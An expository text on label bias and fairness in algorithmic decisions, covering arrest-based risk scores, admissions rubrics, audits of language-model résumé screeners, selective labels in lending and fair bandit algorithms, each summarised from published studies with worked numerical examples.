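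Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, half the people studied commit one offence a year on average and the other half commit three. Police make an arrest for 10% of offences in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second. Two defendants, one from each neighbourhood, were each arrested exactly once last year. If offences happen at random times, their prospects are as follows.

| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
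|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a frequent offender | 71% | 62% |
| Expected offences next year | 2.42 | 2.24 |
| Expected arrests next year | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Suppose two defendants have the same arrest record, but the second lives in a neighbourhood with more police. It takes fewer offences to get that record there, so it is weaker evidence against the second defendant. A model that uses only arrest records gives both defendants the same score. If the model also uses the neighbourhood, it correctly predicts more arrests for the second defendant and rates that person as the greater risk. If merit means not reoffending, adding the neighbourhood has turned a tie into an expected-merit reversal, because the defendant who is less likely to reoffend gets the worse score.

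Zanger-Tishler and colleagues build a more general simulation in which policing and behaviour both affect arrests, and past behaviour is correlated with future behaviour. They set the strength of each of these links at 0.4, with every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If policing has no relation to behaviour, their equations and the earlier formula for reversals imply these shares of pairs in the wrong order:

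| Features | Judged by future arrests | Judged by future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 43% | 45% |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 37% | 49% |

Adding the neighbourhood clearly improves the prediction of arrests, but leaves the ranking by behaviour little better than chance. A model trained on actual behaviour could use the neighbourhood to discount arrests in heavily policed areas, which would lower the share to about 44%. In this simulation, adding the neighbourhood to a model of arrests improves the ranking by behaviour only if the correlation between policing and behaviour is above about 0.28.

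### Leaving features out of real models

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then analysed 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending with a formula that let them adjust the link between district and behaviour.

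The formula gives a 30-year-old with two past arrests a 43% chance of reoffending in an ordinary district. If the link is −0.5, the same person's chance in a heavily policed district is 31%. The simple model had the higher AUC for reoffending when the link was negative, and the complex model did when the link was positive enough. The study therefore shows what a court would have to believe about crime to justify using location, but it can't show whether a court should use it.

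The second case study used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. The data included the true outcome, so the researchers could check the result. Both models predicted future spending. The complex one used all 150 predictors, and the simple one used the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics such as race, age and sex.

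The researchers defined high-need patients as those with at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Whatever the size of the programme, the simple model identified more high-need patients than the complex one and enrolled more Black patients. Both models used the same biased label, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of features. However, the experiment removed all 22 predictors together, so it does not show which of them made the results worse.

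### Admissions scores with an artificial bias

The theorem gives a test for a feature but no practical method for finding good ones, especially when the evidence is text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tried to develop one in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application on a scale from 4 to 20, and most scores fell between 10 and 17.

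The researchers treated these scores as true merit, then biased them by raising each man's score by a random amount averaging *b* points and lowering each woman's by a similar amount. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5, so the average score gap between men and women of equal merit ranged from zero to five points. Because they had added the bias themselves, they could train models on the biased scores and check the results against the originals.

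Text is often turned into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its content, before it is fed to a model. Isley and colleagues did this for résumés, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters, and left out the applicant's stated gender. A model could still use the embeddings to tell men from women, with an AUC of 99.6%.

To measure how far this let the bias through, the researchers used a language model to create a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and other cues. They prove that, for a model that predicts the biased scores perfectly from the embeddings,

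male advantage = advantage with unbiased labels + 2*b* × *s*,

where *s* is how much the change of cues raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If the features contained no trace of gender, *s* would be zero and the model could not treat the two versions differently. In the embeddings, *s* was 91.2%, so nearly all of the bias got through.

The researchers ranked the applicants by predicted score and admitted the top 20%, or about 222 people. The share of women admitted fell as the bias grew, and was effectively zero at *b* = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because men were displacing women who had higher true scores.

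A model may treat men and women differently because it lacks information, even if its labels are unbiased. When the researchers trained a model on the original scores, it favoured the female version of an application by 0.67 points. They think the embeddings missed some qualities that admissions officers valued and that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute. Models given richer information showed almost no preference for the female version.

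### Removing gender or choosing the evidence

To remove signs of gender before making the embedding, Isley and colleagues replaced names and pronouns with neutral ones, but a model could still tell men from women with an AUC of 81.2%. Subtler signs of gender remained in the documents, and a model trained on biased scores could use them.

Another method averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This guarantees that the two versions are treated equally, but it admitted fewer women than the method the researchers prefer, and the students it admitted were weaker. Averaging removed the 0.67-point preference for female versions, which had made up for missing information. A third method removes all information about gender from the features, which forces the same admission rate for men and women even if one group is better qualified.

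Isley and colleagues instead chose the evidence in advance by writing a rubric with admissions staff. It had 396 items: 14 on the essays, 8 on work history, 39 on recommendation letters and 335 on academic record. Language models rated every application on these items, and a standard regression predicted the biased scores from the ratings.

The rubric model treated male and female versions almost identically. It produced the most gender-balanced classes and the highest average true scores of the methods tested at every level of bias. A model that used both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately but the true scores less accurately, which is consistent with the feature theorem.

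The test favored the rubric in two ways. First, the bias was synthetic and depended only on gender, whereas real evaluators might undervalue particular schools, careers or writing styles that appear in the rubric. Second, officers had based the "true" scores largely on the qualities the rubric lists. If admissions staff value the wrong qualities, a rubric written with their help will reward those qualities too.

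Rubric weights can also reflect bias, as Isley and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose public service raises an applicant's true score by one point, and 60% of women but only 40% of men have done it. If there are equal numbers of men and women and the model uses no other features, a bias of *b* = 2.5 lowers the average recorded score of people with public service by 0.5 points and raises everyone else's by 0.5. This cancels the one-point advantage, so the model would give no credit for public service. It would still treat the male and female versions of each application identically, but it would undervalue a quality that more women have. In the experiment, the share of women stayed stable even when the bias was large, so this effect was evidently small.

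### When leaving a group out may help

Collecting more data about a group that gets poor results can make those results worse if the group's labels are biased. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven datasets, using one of them twice for different groups. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, then tested the models against the original labels.

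The table shows how well the other features predict group membership, as an AUC. The gap is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points. The last column shows how the gap changes when the training data contains nobody from the disadvantaged group, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Positive label and disadvantaged group | AUC for group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% flipped | Change from leaving the group out, 20% flipped |
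|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | −1 ± 8 |
| High income, unmarried people | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | −13 ± 6 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | +2 ± 4 |
| Low violent crime, non-white | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | −11 ± 17 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | −1 ± 6 |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | −9 ± 17 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, women | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | +3 ± 3 |
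| Skin condition, dark skin | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | −5 ± 8 |

Leaving the group out of the data narrowed the gap in six of eight cases. But the change was larger than its standard deviation only for unmarried people, and leaving them out narrowed the gap by 7 points even with the original labels. So the evidence that a group can benefit from being left out is suggestive at best.

The evidence is stronger that biased labels do more damage than missing records. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group's training records never changed the gap by more than three points. Flipping all of the group's positive labels raised the gap to 55 points for women's incomes and 48 points for women's X-rays.

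The harm was greatest where other features revealed a person's group, consistent with Isley and colleagues' formula. When features reveal little about the group, as in the employment data, the model also makes errors about people whose labels aren't biased. It then selects fewer people from both groups, so the gap between them can be small even when the model has become less accurate overall.

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" that measures how few records a group has, how strongly other features reveal group membership, and how biased the group's labels seem. The third measure averages two differences between the groups. One is the difference in AUC within each group, and the other is the difference in how often a qualified member of one group outranks an unqualified member of the other. For the COMPAS model that Kallus and Zhou trained, these differences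 are −0.036 and 0.209. Their average is about 0.09, which points toward bias against Black defendants.

Such a result is a reason to investigate but does not prove label bias. The same difference can arise with perfect labels if one group has a higher share of qualified people and the model's scores reflect this. The measure can also miss bias because it relies on the recorded labels.

### What each repair assumes

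Every repair replaces the missing information about merit with an assumption.

| Repair | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Train on a better label | Someone can measure merit more directly, and the new measure does not repeat the old bias |
| Reweight records or correct the training objective | The developer knows how the bias arose, such as the error rate in each group |
| Remove features | The developer knows how each feature relates to merit once the other features are held fixed |
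| Use a rubric | Experts can list what matters, and the bias has little relation to the items on the list |
| Leave out a group with biased labels | The features predict merit in the same way for every group |
| Rank by an agreed standard | More of each feature means more merit, and the weights are right |

Isley and colleagues point out that reweighting and similar corrections depend on strong assumptions about how bias entered the labels. As with the hiring scores earlier, a correction that uses the wrong rate can leave a reversal in place. The reversal between the two defendants would remain if the correction assumed that police make an arrest for 25% of offences in the heavily policed area instead of 30%.

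Ranking by an agreed standard tries to avoid predicting the biased label altogether. In Schoeffer, Kuehl and Valera (2021), in *A Ranking Approach to Fair Classification*, an expert first states whether more or less of each feature is better. The method then scales every feature from 0 to 1 and imagines a candidate with the best observed value of each, called the North Star. Candidates rank by their distance from it, so that a smaller distance is better:

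distance = Σ *weight* × (1 − *scaled feature*).

The running example is a simulated graduate school that gave men an unfair bonus. It admitted a man with scores of 147 for verbal reasoning, 144 for quantitative reasoning and 3.0 for writing, and rejected a woman with 153, 147 and 3.5. She scored higher on every test, so she ranks above him whatever positive weights the tests are given. A model trained to copy the school's decisions could learn to rank him above her.

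When candidates have different strengths, their ranking depends on how much weight each feature gets. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest learning these weights from past decisions, but this reintroduces some of the bias. In their simulation, the school put 56% of its total test weight on quantitative reasoning, while the method estimated 73%. Part of the gap may come from how the method measures importance. But men also had higher quantitative scores on average, so a bonus for men made that test look more important than it was. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a further adjustment that reduces the weight of features correlated with gender.

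The method also assumes that a higher value always indicates more merit, but in Sethi and Somanathan's example, more training did not always do so.

Fairness constraints on the model's decisions are another possible correction for biased labels, with assumptions of their own about how the groups compare.

Using a better label is the fix with the strongest evidence, since Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the results with patients' actual illnesses. If measuring merit for everyone costs too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small sample. For example, a hospital might thoroughly examine a few hundred patients, which may be too few to train a model but could be enough to compare two sets of features. Where even a sample is impossible, as with undetected crime, they recommend simulating the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether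 the same features perform best each time.

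## Testing language models that screen résumés

An auditor who cannot measure merit can still detect some reversals by building pairs of résumés in which one candidate is clearly better. If one résumé has every relevant qualification in the other plus one more, a sensible screener should prefer it, whatever the extra qualification is worth. These dominance pairs are especially useful for testing large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An employer can use one without training it on past hires, so there may be no labels to check.

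### Building pairs with a known order

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles, most of them in technology. For each job, a language model wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. It then wrote weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications at random, and stronger versions by adding one to three that the employer preferred but did not require.

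Let *R(A)* be the set of A's qualifications that are relevant to the job. The rule is then

A is better than B if *R(A)* ⊃ *R(B)*, and equal to B if *R(A)* = *R(B)*,

where ⊃ means that A has everything B has and something more. If each candidate has a qualification that the other lacks, the rule gives no verdict.

The researchers showed nine models two résumés at a time, in random order. The models could choose either candidate or abstain, and the prompt told them to abstain if the candidates were equally qualified. This gives two measures:

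- Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chooses the better candidate.
- Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which the model abstains.

Some pairs have flaws. In one published example, the stronger résumé adds experience with automation but omits a line about managing budgets, probably because the instructions kept both versions about the same length. The researchers inspected 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. They also removed pairs with only trivial differences. These removals changed no model's criterion validity by more than 0.03.

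### Wrong choices and abstentions

The table gives criterion validity when candidates differ by one or three qualifications. The first figure in each cell is for résumés that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, and the second is for those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is an estimate of how often the model chose the weaker candidate across all unequal pairs, calculated as its average error rate times the share of errors that were wrong choices.

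| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Errors that were wrong choices | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.99 | 7% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.98, 0.98 | 6% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.83, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 10% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.95 | 6% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74, 0.82 | 0.96, 0.99 | 12% | 1% |
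| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73, 0.84 | 0.95, 0.99 | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.86, 0.97 | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.88 | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.81 | 65% | 18% |

When one qualification separates the candidates, Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest criterion validity, no better than chance. But across all unequal pairs, it chose the weaker candidate in only 2% and abstained in about 31%. Llama 3.1 8B has higher criterion validity, but it chose the weaker candidate in about nine times as many pairs. For the median model, only 7% of errors were choices of the weaker candidate, and the rest were abstentions.

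How much an abstention harms the better candidate depends on what the employer does next. If a recruiter reads both résumés carefully, the better candidate still has a good chance, and Llama 3.3 70B is much safer than Llama 3.1 8B. If the employer tosses a coin instead, half of the abstentions become reversals. Reversals then make up about 18% of pairs for Llama 3.3 70B, 23% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4% for GPT-5.

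Some abstentions may be right. Seven of eight models abstained when comparing a candidate who had a Harvard computer science degree with one who listed no education. Castleman and colleagues count this as an error, but the job required a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which the second candidate may have had. In another pair, six of nine models abstained when the stronger candidate's only advantage was a sentence in the résumé summary claiming to be curious and passionate about technology.

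The researchers also tested résumés that real job seekers had posted on Reddit, after adding and removing qualifications in the same way. For software engineers, criterion validity was 0.09 lower on average than with the artificial résumés, mostly because the models abstained more often rather than choosing the weaker candidate. Eight of the nine models chose the weaker candidate in at most about 1% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 13%.

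Rating candidates one at a time can produce ties too. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models played human resources managers and reviewed completed hiring questionnaires. None of them rated any candidate "not recommended", and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate.

### Equally qualified candidates

Castleman and colleagues built equal pairs by rewording a base résumé without changing its qualifications and adding signals of race and sex to each version. Half of these pairs used names as the signal, such as Latoya Coleman or Connor Koch, and the other half used an award or a role in a professional association.

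For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of pairs with equally qualified candidates, GPT-5 in 98%, Gemma 3 12B in 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Llama 3.3 70B abstained in 96%, which is less impressive because it also often abstained when one candidate was better. A model that always abstained would have perfect discriminant validity and a criterion validity of zero. Some models wrote that the candidates were equally qualified but still chose one for "better formatting", although the résumés were formatted similarly.

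A model that chooses between equally qualified candidates does not reverse their order of merit, but it is still unfair if it consistently prefers one group. When the researchers did not let the models abstain, several chose White men less often than other candidates, while GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups.

The gap was larger when résumés mentioned awards or associations than when they signaled race and gender through names alone. In the first case, models that could abstain chose White men in 14% of pairs of equally qualified candidates and members of the other three groups in 22% to 25%. With names alone, they chose White men in 10% and members of the other groups in 11% to 12%.

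One possible reason is that the awards and associations differed in more than race. For example, a Black man's résumé might say he was president of the "Black Men in Computer Science Association", while a White man's résumé might say he was chair of the "European Computer Science Society". A model could give more weight to one of these roles for reasons unrelated to the candidate's race.

### Why audits find bias in opposite directions

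Employers and courts care which groups a screening model favors, if any. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites the case as a reason to audit language models.

An earlier audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), found a strong preference for White candidates. It used three models that turn texts into embeddings, the lists of numbers described above, and selected the 10% of résumés whose embeddings were closest to that of the job description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. In tests comparing Black and White men, White men always had the advantage.

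These results depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the makeup of the American population. When they used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have responded partly to how common a name was. But real applicants would also include more people with common White names, so the original result could still matter in practice.

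Gao and colleagues tested chat models instead. They showed each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in their names, one applicant at a time, and asked whether to offer a phone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, applicants with White names got a yes 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. In a field experiment with human recruiters at large American companies, the gap was about 1.6 points.

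All 13 models from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias after initial training caused the change, but their experiment could not test this. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. The newest model in the audit came out in April 2026, so the results may not hold for later models.

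A model can have a small average gap between groups and still make many arbitrary decisions. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by only 3.01 points, but changing the name changed its decision in 3,643 pairs (15%). In many of these pairs, the White name got the interview.

Bias can also be larger when a model compares candidates directly. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs and then repeat the choice with the male and female names swapped. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible. A slight preference that hardly affects a score can still decide the choice between two similar candidates.

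In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had seemed unbiased then chose Black candidates and women for interviews at higher rates than white candidates and men, with gaps of up to 12%, even though the prompts included instructions not to discriminate. An audit with a short, generic prompt may therefore miss a bias that appears once an employer adds its own instructions.

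Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by changing the models' internal calculations. They compared a model's average internal activity for texts about different groups to find a direction associated with race or sex, then shifted the activity for each résumé along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This typically brought the gap below 1%. It also helped when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, which would remain after names were removed.

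### The order of the candidates

The order in which candidates appear can matter more than their sex. The models Rozado tested chose the first résumé 63.5% of the time. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that three older models favoured the first résumé when both candidates were strong and the second when both were weak.

Letting the order of the résumés affect the choice would do little harm if it only settled ties. To test this, Yin and colleagues used temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. At zero temperature, a model may always choose whichever candidate comes first. At a higher temperature, it sometimes chooses the other, so repeating the comparison many times in both orders can show which candidate it prefers overall. In one case, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. At zero temperature, the order could therefore make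 it choose the candidate it preferred less overall, though that candidate did not necessarily have less merit.

Castleman and colleagues randomised the order, which stops position from systematically favouring one group but does not prevent individual mistakes. Longer lists may raise further problems. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of position bias mostly compare two to five options at a time, whereas a recruiter may have hundreds of applicants.

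### How people act on recommendations

Employers often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two of the five were White, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth had worked in a different occupation.

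Participants showed no significant racial preference without recommendations, but largely followed simulated AI recommendations when they received them. For high-status jobs, the probability of choosing more White than non-White candidates was 49% without recommendations, 90% when the system recommended only White candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-White ones. Recommending only non-White candidates lowered this probability by about 45 percentage points even among participants who thought the recommendations were poor.

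Because the four main candidates were about equally qualified, following the advice did not mean choosing someone worse. The experiment therefore shows that bias can spread from a model to a person, but not that people would choose a clearly less qualified candidate on a model's advice. However, in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), participants chose the unqualified fifth candidate, whom the system never recommended. The researchers treated these choices as signs of inattention and excluded the trials. Professional recruiters might make fewer such mistakes.

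The admissions officers whom Lee and colleagues studied barely responded to a model's score, perhaps because they were professionals choosing among real applicants of varying quality. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists that were fairer by gender than those an AI system produced alone, and that more deliberation by recruiters led to fairer results.

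Human review may work less well if recruiters read a model's summaries instead of the résumés. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* found that changing signals of race or gender in a résumé sometimes led to meaningfully different summaries, more often for race than for gender.

### Candidates with different strengths

Dominance pairs cover only a small part of the choices that employers face. Suppose a job lists ten qualifications, and each applicant has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the others. The chance that one of two applicants has everything the other has and more is

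2 × (0.75¹⁰ − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 11%.

With five qualifications the chance is 41%, and with twenty it is under 1%. Real qualifications often go together, which would raise these figures, but in many pairs each applicant will still have something the other lacks, as when one has more experience and the other a better degree. Castleman and colleagues argue that a model that compares pairs reliably can also rank a large pool. But passing a dominance test shows that a model is reliable only for pairs with an obvious answer. For the rest, the correct order depends on how much each qualification is worth.

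Models can be inconsistent about these choices. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov) found that adding an inferior candidate could change how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between two others. Suppose candidate A has more experience and candidate B has a better degree. Adding candidate C, who resembles A but is slightly worse in every way, makes the models more likely to choose A over B. A model could pass every dominance test by always preferring A to C and still treat B unfairly.

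A dominance test also assumes that the employer's list of qualifications is right. If a required degree has little to do with performance, a model can have perfect criterion validity and still reject people who would do better work. To check whether the qualifications predict performance, an employer would have to compare them with people's later work, and include people the screener would have rejected.

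## Learning about merit only from the people selected

An employer can rarely check whether it rejects good people, because it never sees the work of anyone it turned away. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans, and a judge learns whether defendants return to court only after releasing them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call such records selectively labelled, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone observes. Even if every recorded outcome is correct, the records can be misleading about the people whose outcomes are missing.

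### Mistakes that prevent their own correction

Suppose a lender breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. In one group of applicants, 80% would repay, but the lender has no experience with the group. It makes ten trial loans and will stop lending to the group if fewer than seven borrowers repay, which has a 12% chance. If six repay, the lender will refuse every later applicant from the group, even if it lends the money to people from another group in which only 75% repay. Because it makes no new loans to the first group, that group's recorded repayment rate will stay at 60% for as long as the policy lasts.

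An underestimate can last, but an overestimate tends to disappear because the lender keeps lending to the group and sees who repays. If only 60% of the group would repay, there is a 38% chance that at least seven of the first ten borrowers do. The lender's estimate is then too high, but it falls towards 60% as the lender collects more records.

Selective labels also distort fairness audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would repay, and the lender accepts 90 of the men and 40 of the women. The true positive rates are 90% and 40%. But the lender sees outcomes only for people it accepted, and among them the rate is 100% for both sexes because everyone in that group was accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this gap is always zero among accepted people, however large it is among all applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention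 Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers systematically misstate both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for all applicants.

Lenders often fill the gaps with predicted outcomes for rejected applicants, a practice known as reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in these predictions distort the apparent difference between two groups' repayment rates:

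apparent gap = true gap + (*r₁e₁* − *r₀e₀*).

Here *r* is the share of a group that the lender rejects, and *e* is the amount by which the model overestimates the repayment rate of those rejected. Suppose the lender rejects 20% of men and 60% of women, and the model underestimates the repayment rate of rejected applicants by ten percentage points for both sexes. Women will then appear four points less likely to repay than men, even if both repay at the same rate.

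Differences between decision makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a method that uses these differences. But if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the only direct way to learn how those defendants would behave is to release some of them.

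### Repeated choices with unknown rewards

The standard model for learning from one's own choices is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces *k* machines, each with an unknown average payout. In each round, the player picks one machine and sees only what that machine pays. For a lender, the machines could be *k* categories of applicant, with a reward of 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise.

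Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. A lender who spends 100 rounds on an option that averages 0.7 when the best averages 0.8 has a regret of 10. To keep regret low, the lender has to exploit the options that look best and also explore the others in case one is better.

A common strategy, upper confidence bound (UCB), puts a confidence interval around each option's estimated average and chooses the option whose interval has the highest upper end. Given the intervals 0.60–0.80 and 0.45–0.85, it chooses the second, despite the lower estimate, because that option could be better. If the second option performs poorly, its interval shrinks and the algorithm switches to the first. This is an efficient way to learn, but it can favour a worse option just because less is known about it.

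### A rule that applies while learning

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, propose a rule against such favouritism. Let *μᵢ* be option *i*'s true average reward and *pᵢ* its chance of selection in a given round. An algorithm is δ-fair if, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of options,

*pᵢ > pⱼ* only if *μᵢ > μⱼ*.

The rule refers to true averages, so a lender who favours one category because of a misleading estimate breaks it, however reasonable the estimate was. But the rule does not depend on individual outcomes, so lending to someone from the best category is fair even if that person defaults.

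The rule requires equally good options to have equal chances of being chosen, but it allows a better option to have the same chance as a worse one, so choosing at random always satisfies it. A lender who knew all the averages could also satisfy it by always choosing the best option and breaking ties at random. Fairness and profit therefore conflict only while the lender is learning the averages.

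### Chained confidence intervals

The algorithm that Joseph and colleagues designed, FairBandits, favours an option only when the evidence rules out a mistake, up to the small probability δ. It works as follows:

1. Start with all options active, each with an interval from 0 to 1.
2. Find the active option whose interval reaches highest.
3. Link every two active options whose intervals overlap. Keep the options connected to the leader, either directly or through a chain of links, and drop the others permanently.
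4. Choose one of the remaining options at random, with equal chances, and use the reward to update its interval.
5. Repeat from step 2.

After *t* rounds, the interval for an option chosen *n* times extends this far on either side of its average reward so far:

√( ln( (π(*t* + 1))² / 3δ ) / 2*n* ).

These intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all contain the true averages in every round. With δ = 0.05, the interval for an option chosen 250 times in 1,000 rounds still extends about 0.19 on either side of the estimate.

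Suppose four options have these intervals:

| Option | Interval | Overlaps with | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60–0.80 | B | 1/3 |
| B | 0.55–0.70 | A and C | 1/3 |
| C | 0.40–0.58 | B | 1/3 |
| D | 0.10–0.30 | None | 0 |

If the intervals are right, A must be better than C, yet both get the same chance because of B. A and B might both average 0.65, so A can't have a better chance than B. B and C might both average 0.56, so B can't have a better chance than C. Therefore, A can't have a better chance than C either.

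If the true averages are at the midpoints of the intervals, the lender earns an average of 0.605 per round, compared with 0.70 from always choosing A. The lender stops choosing C once C's interval no longer overlaps with B's, for example when B's has narrowed to 0.57–0.68 and C's to 0.42–0.56. It then chooses A and B with equal probability until their intervals separate too.

### The cost in learning time

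Without the fairness rule, algorithms can start to do well after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *k*, the number of options. FairBandits may need about *k*³ rounds, so doubling the number of options can multiply its learning time by eight instead of two. Its total regret over *T* rounds is at most proportional to √(*k*³*T*), apart from a logarithmic factor.

Joseph and colleagues also prove that no fair algorithm can avoid this dependence on *k* in the worst case. Their proof uses a series of options, each with an average that takes one of two values 1/(3*k*) apart. Neighbouring options have a substantial chance of being equally good, so a fair algorithm has to treat them alike until it can tell their averages apart, which takes about *k*² observations of an option. Until then, every option has the same chance of being chosen, so collecting that many observations of even one option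 takes about *k*³ rounds. During those rounds, the lender earns about 1/2 per round, although the best option pays at least 2/3.

Fairness slows learning less when the options differ clearly, because the chain breaks sooner. When decisions also depend on applicants' features, the delay depends on how those features relate to merit. If merit is a weighted sum of the features, the learning time grows only polynomially with the number of features.

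It can grow exponentially if merit requires a particular combination of features, for example if people repay only if they have a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier defaults. Twenty yes/no features have more than a million possible combinations. A fair algorithm cannot act on a guess about which features matter and correct itself later, as an ordinary algorithm can.

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies a setting where fairness adds much less regret. An example is a video platform that repeatedly chooses among the same creators for viewers who arrive at random. When rewards are linear in the viewer's features, the lowest achievable regret over *T* rounds grows in proportion to (log *T*)² with the fairness rule and log *T* without it. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would therefore roughly quadruple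 the regret with the rule and double it without. The fairness guarantee covers every possible viewer, including kinds that have not yet arrived.

### Applicants from unknown groups

In the original model, each round brings one applicant from each of *k* known groups, and the decision maker chooses exactly one. In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) drop these assumptions. The number of applicants can vary from round to round, and the decision maker can select one person, a fixed number or everyone who seems good enough. The algorithm does not need to know anyone's group because it applies the rule to every pair of individuals, so the rule holds however they are later divided into groups.

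The method estimates a single formula for merit from past outcomes and gives each applicant a confidence interval. It then fills places one chain at a time, starting from the top, and draws lots within the last chain if there isn't room for everyone in it. If A, B, C and D in the example were individual applicants for two jobs, A, B and C would each have a two-thirds chance of being hired. With three jobs, all three would be hired.

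In return, the method assumes that one weighted sum of features predicts merit for everyone. The original model let the formula differ between groups, which matters if test scores, for example, mean less among students whose families can afford tutors. A single formula can allow for such differences only if the features include group membership. Neither version corrects biased labels, since both treat the observed reward as a noisy but unbiased measure of merit.

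Outcomes may not be comparable across groups, so *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) compares candidates by their rank within their own group, as Kearns and colleagues did for professors from different subfields.

### Decisions with long-run effects

Hiring someone can change who applies next year. A firm that recruits from an unfamiliar background may lose some productivity at first but end up with a stronger pool of applicants. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) therefore judge a choice by its long-term reward, with later rewards counting for less. Their rule allows a firm to favour one choice over another only if the favoured choice has a higher long-term reward.

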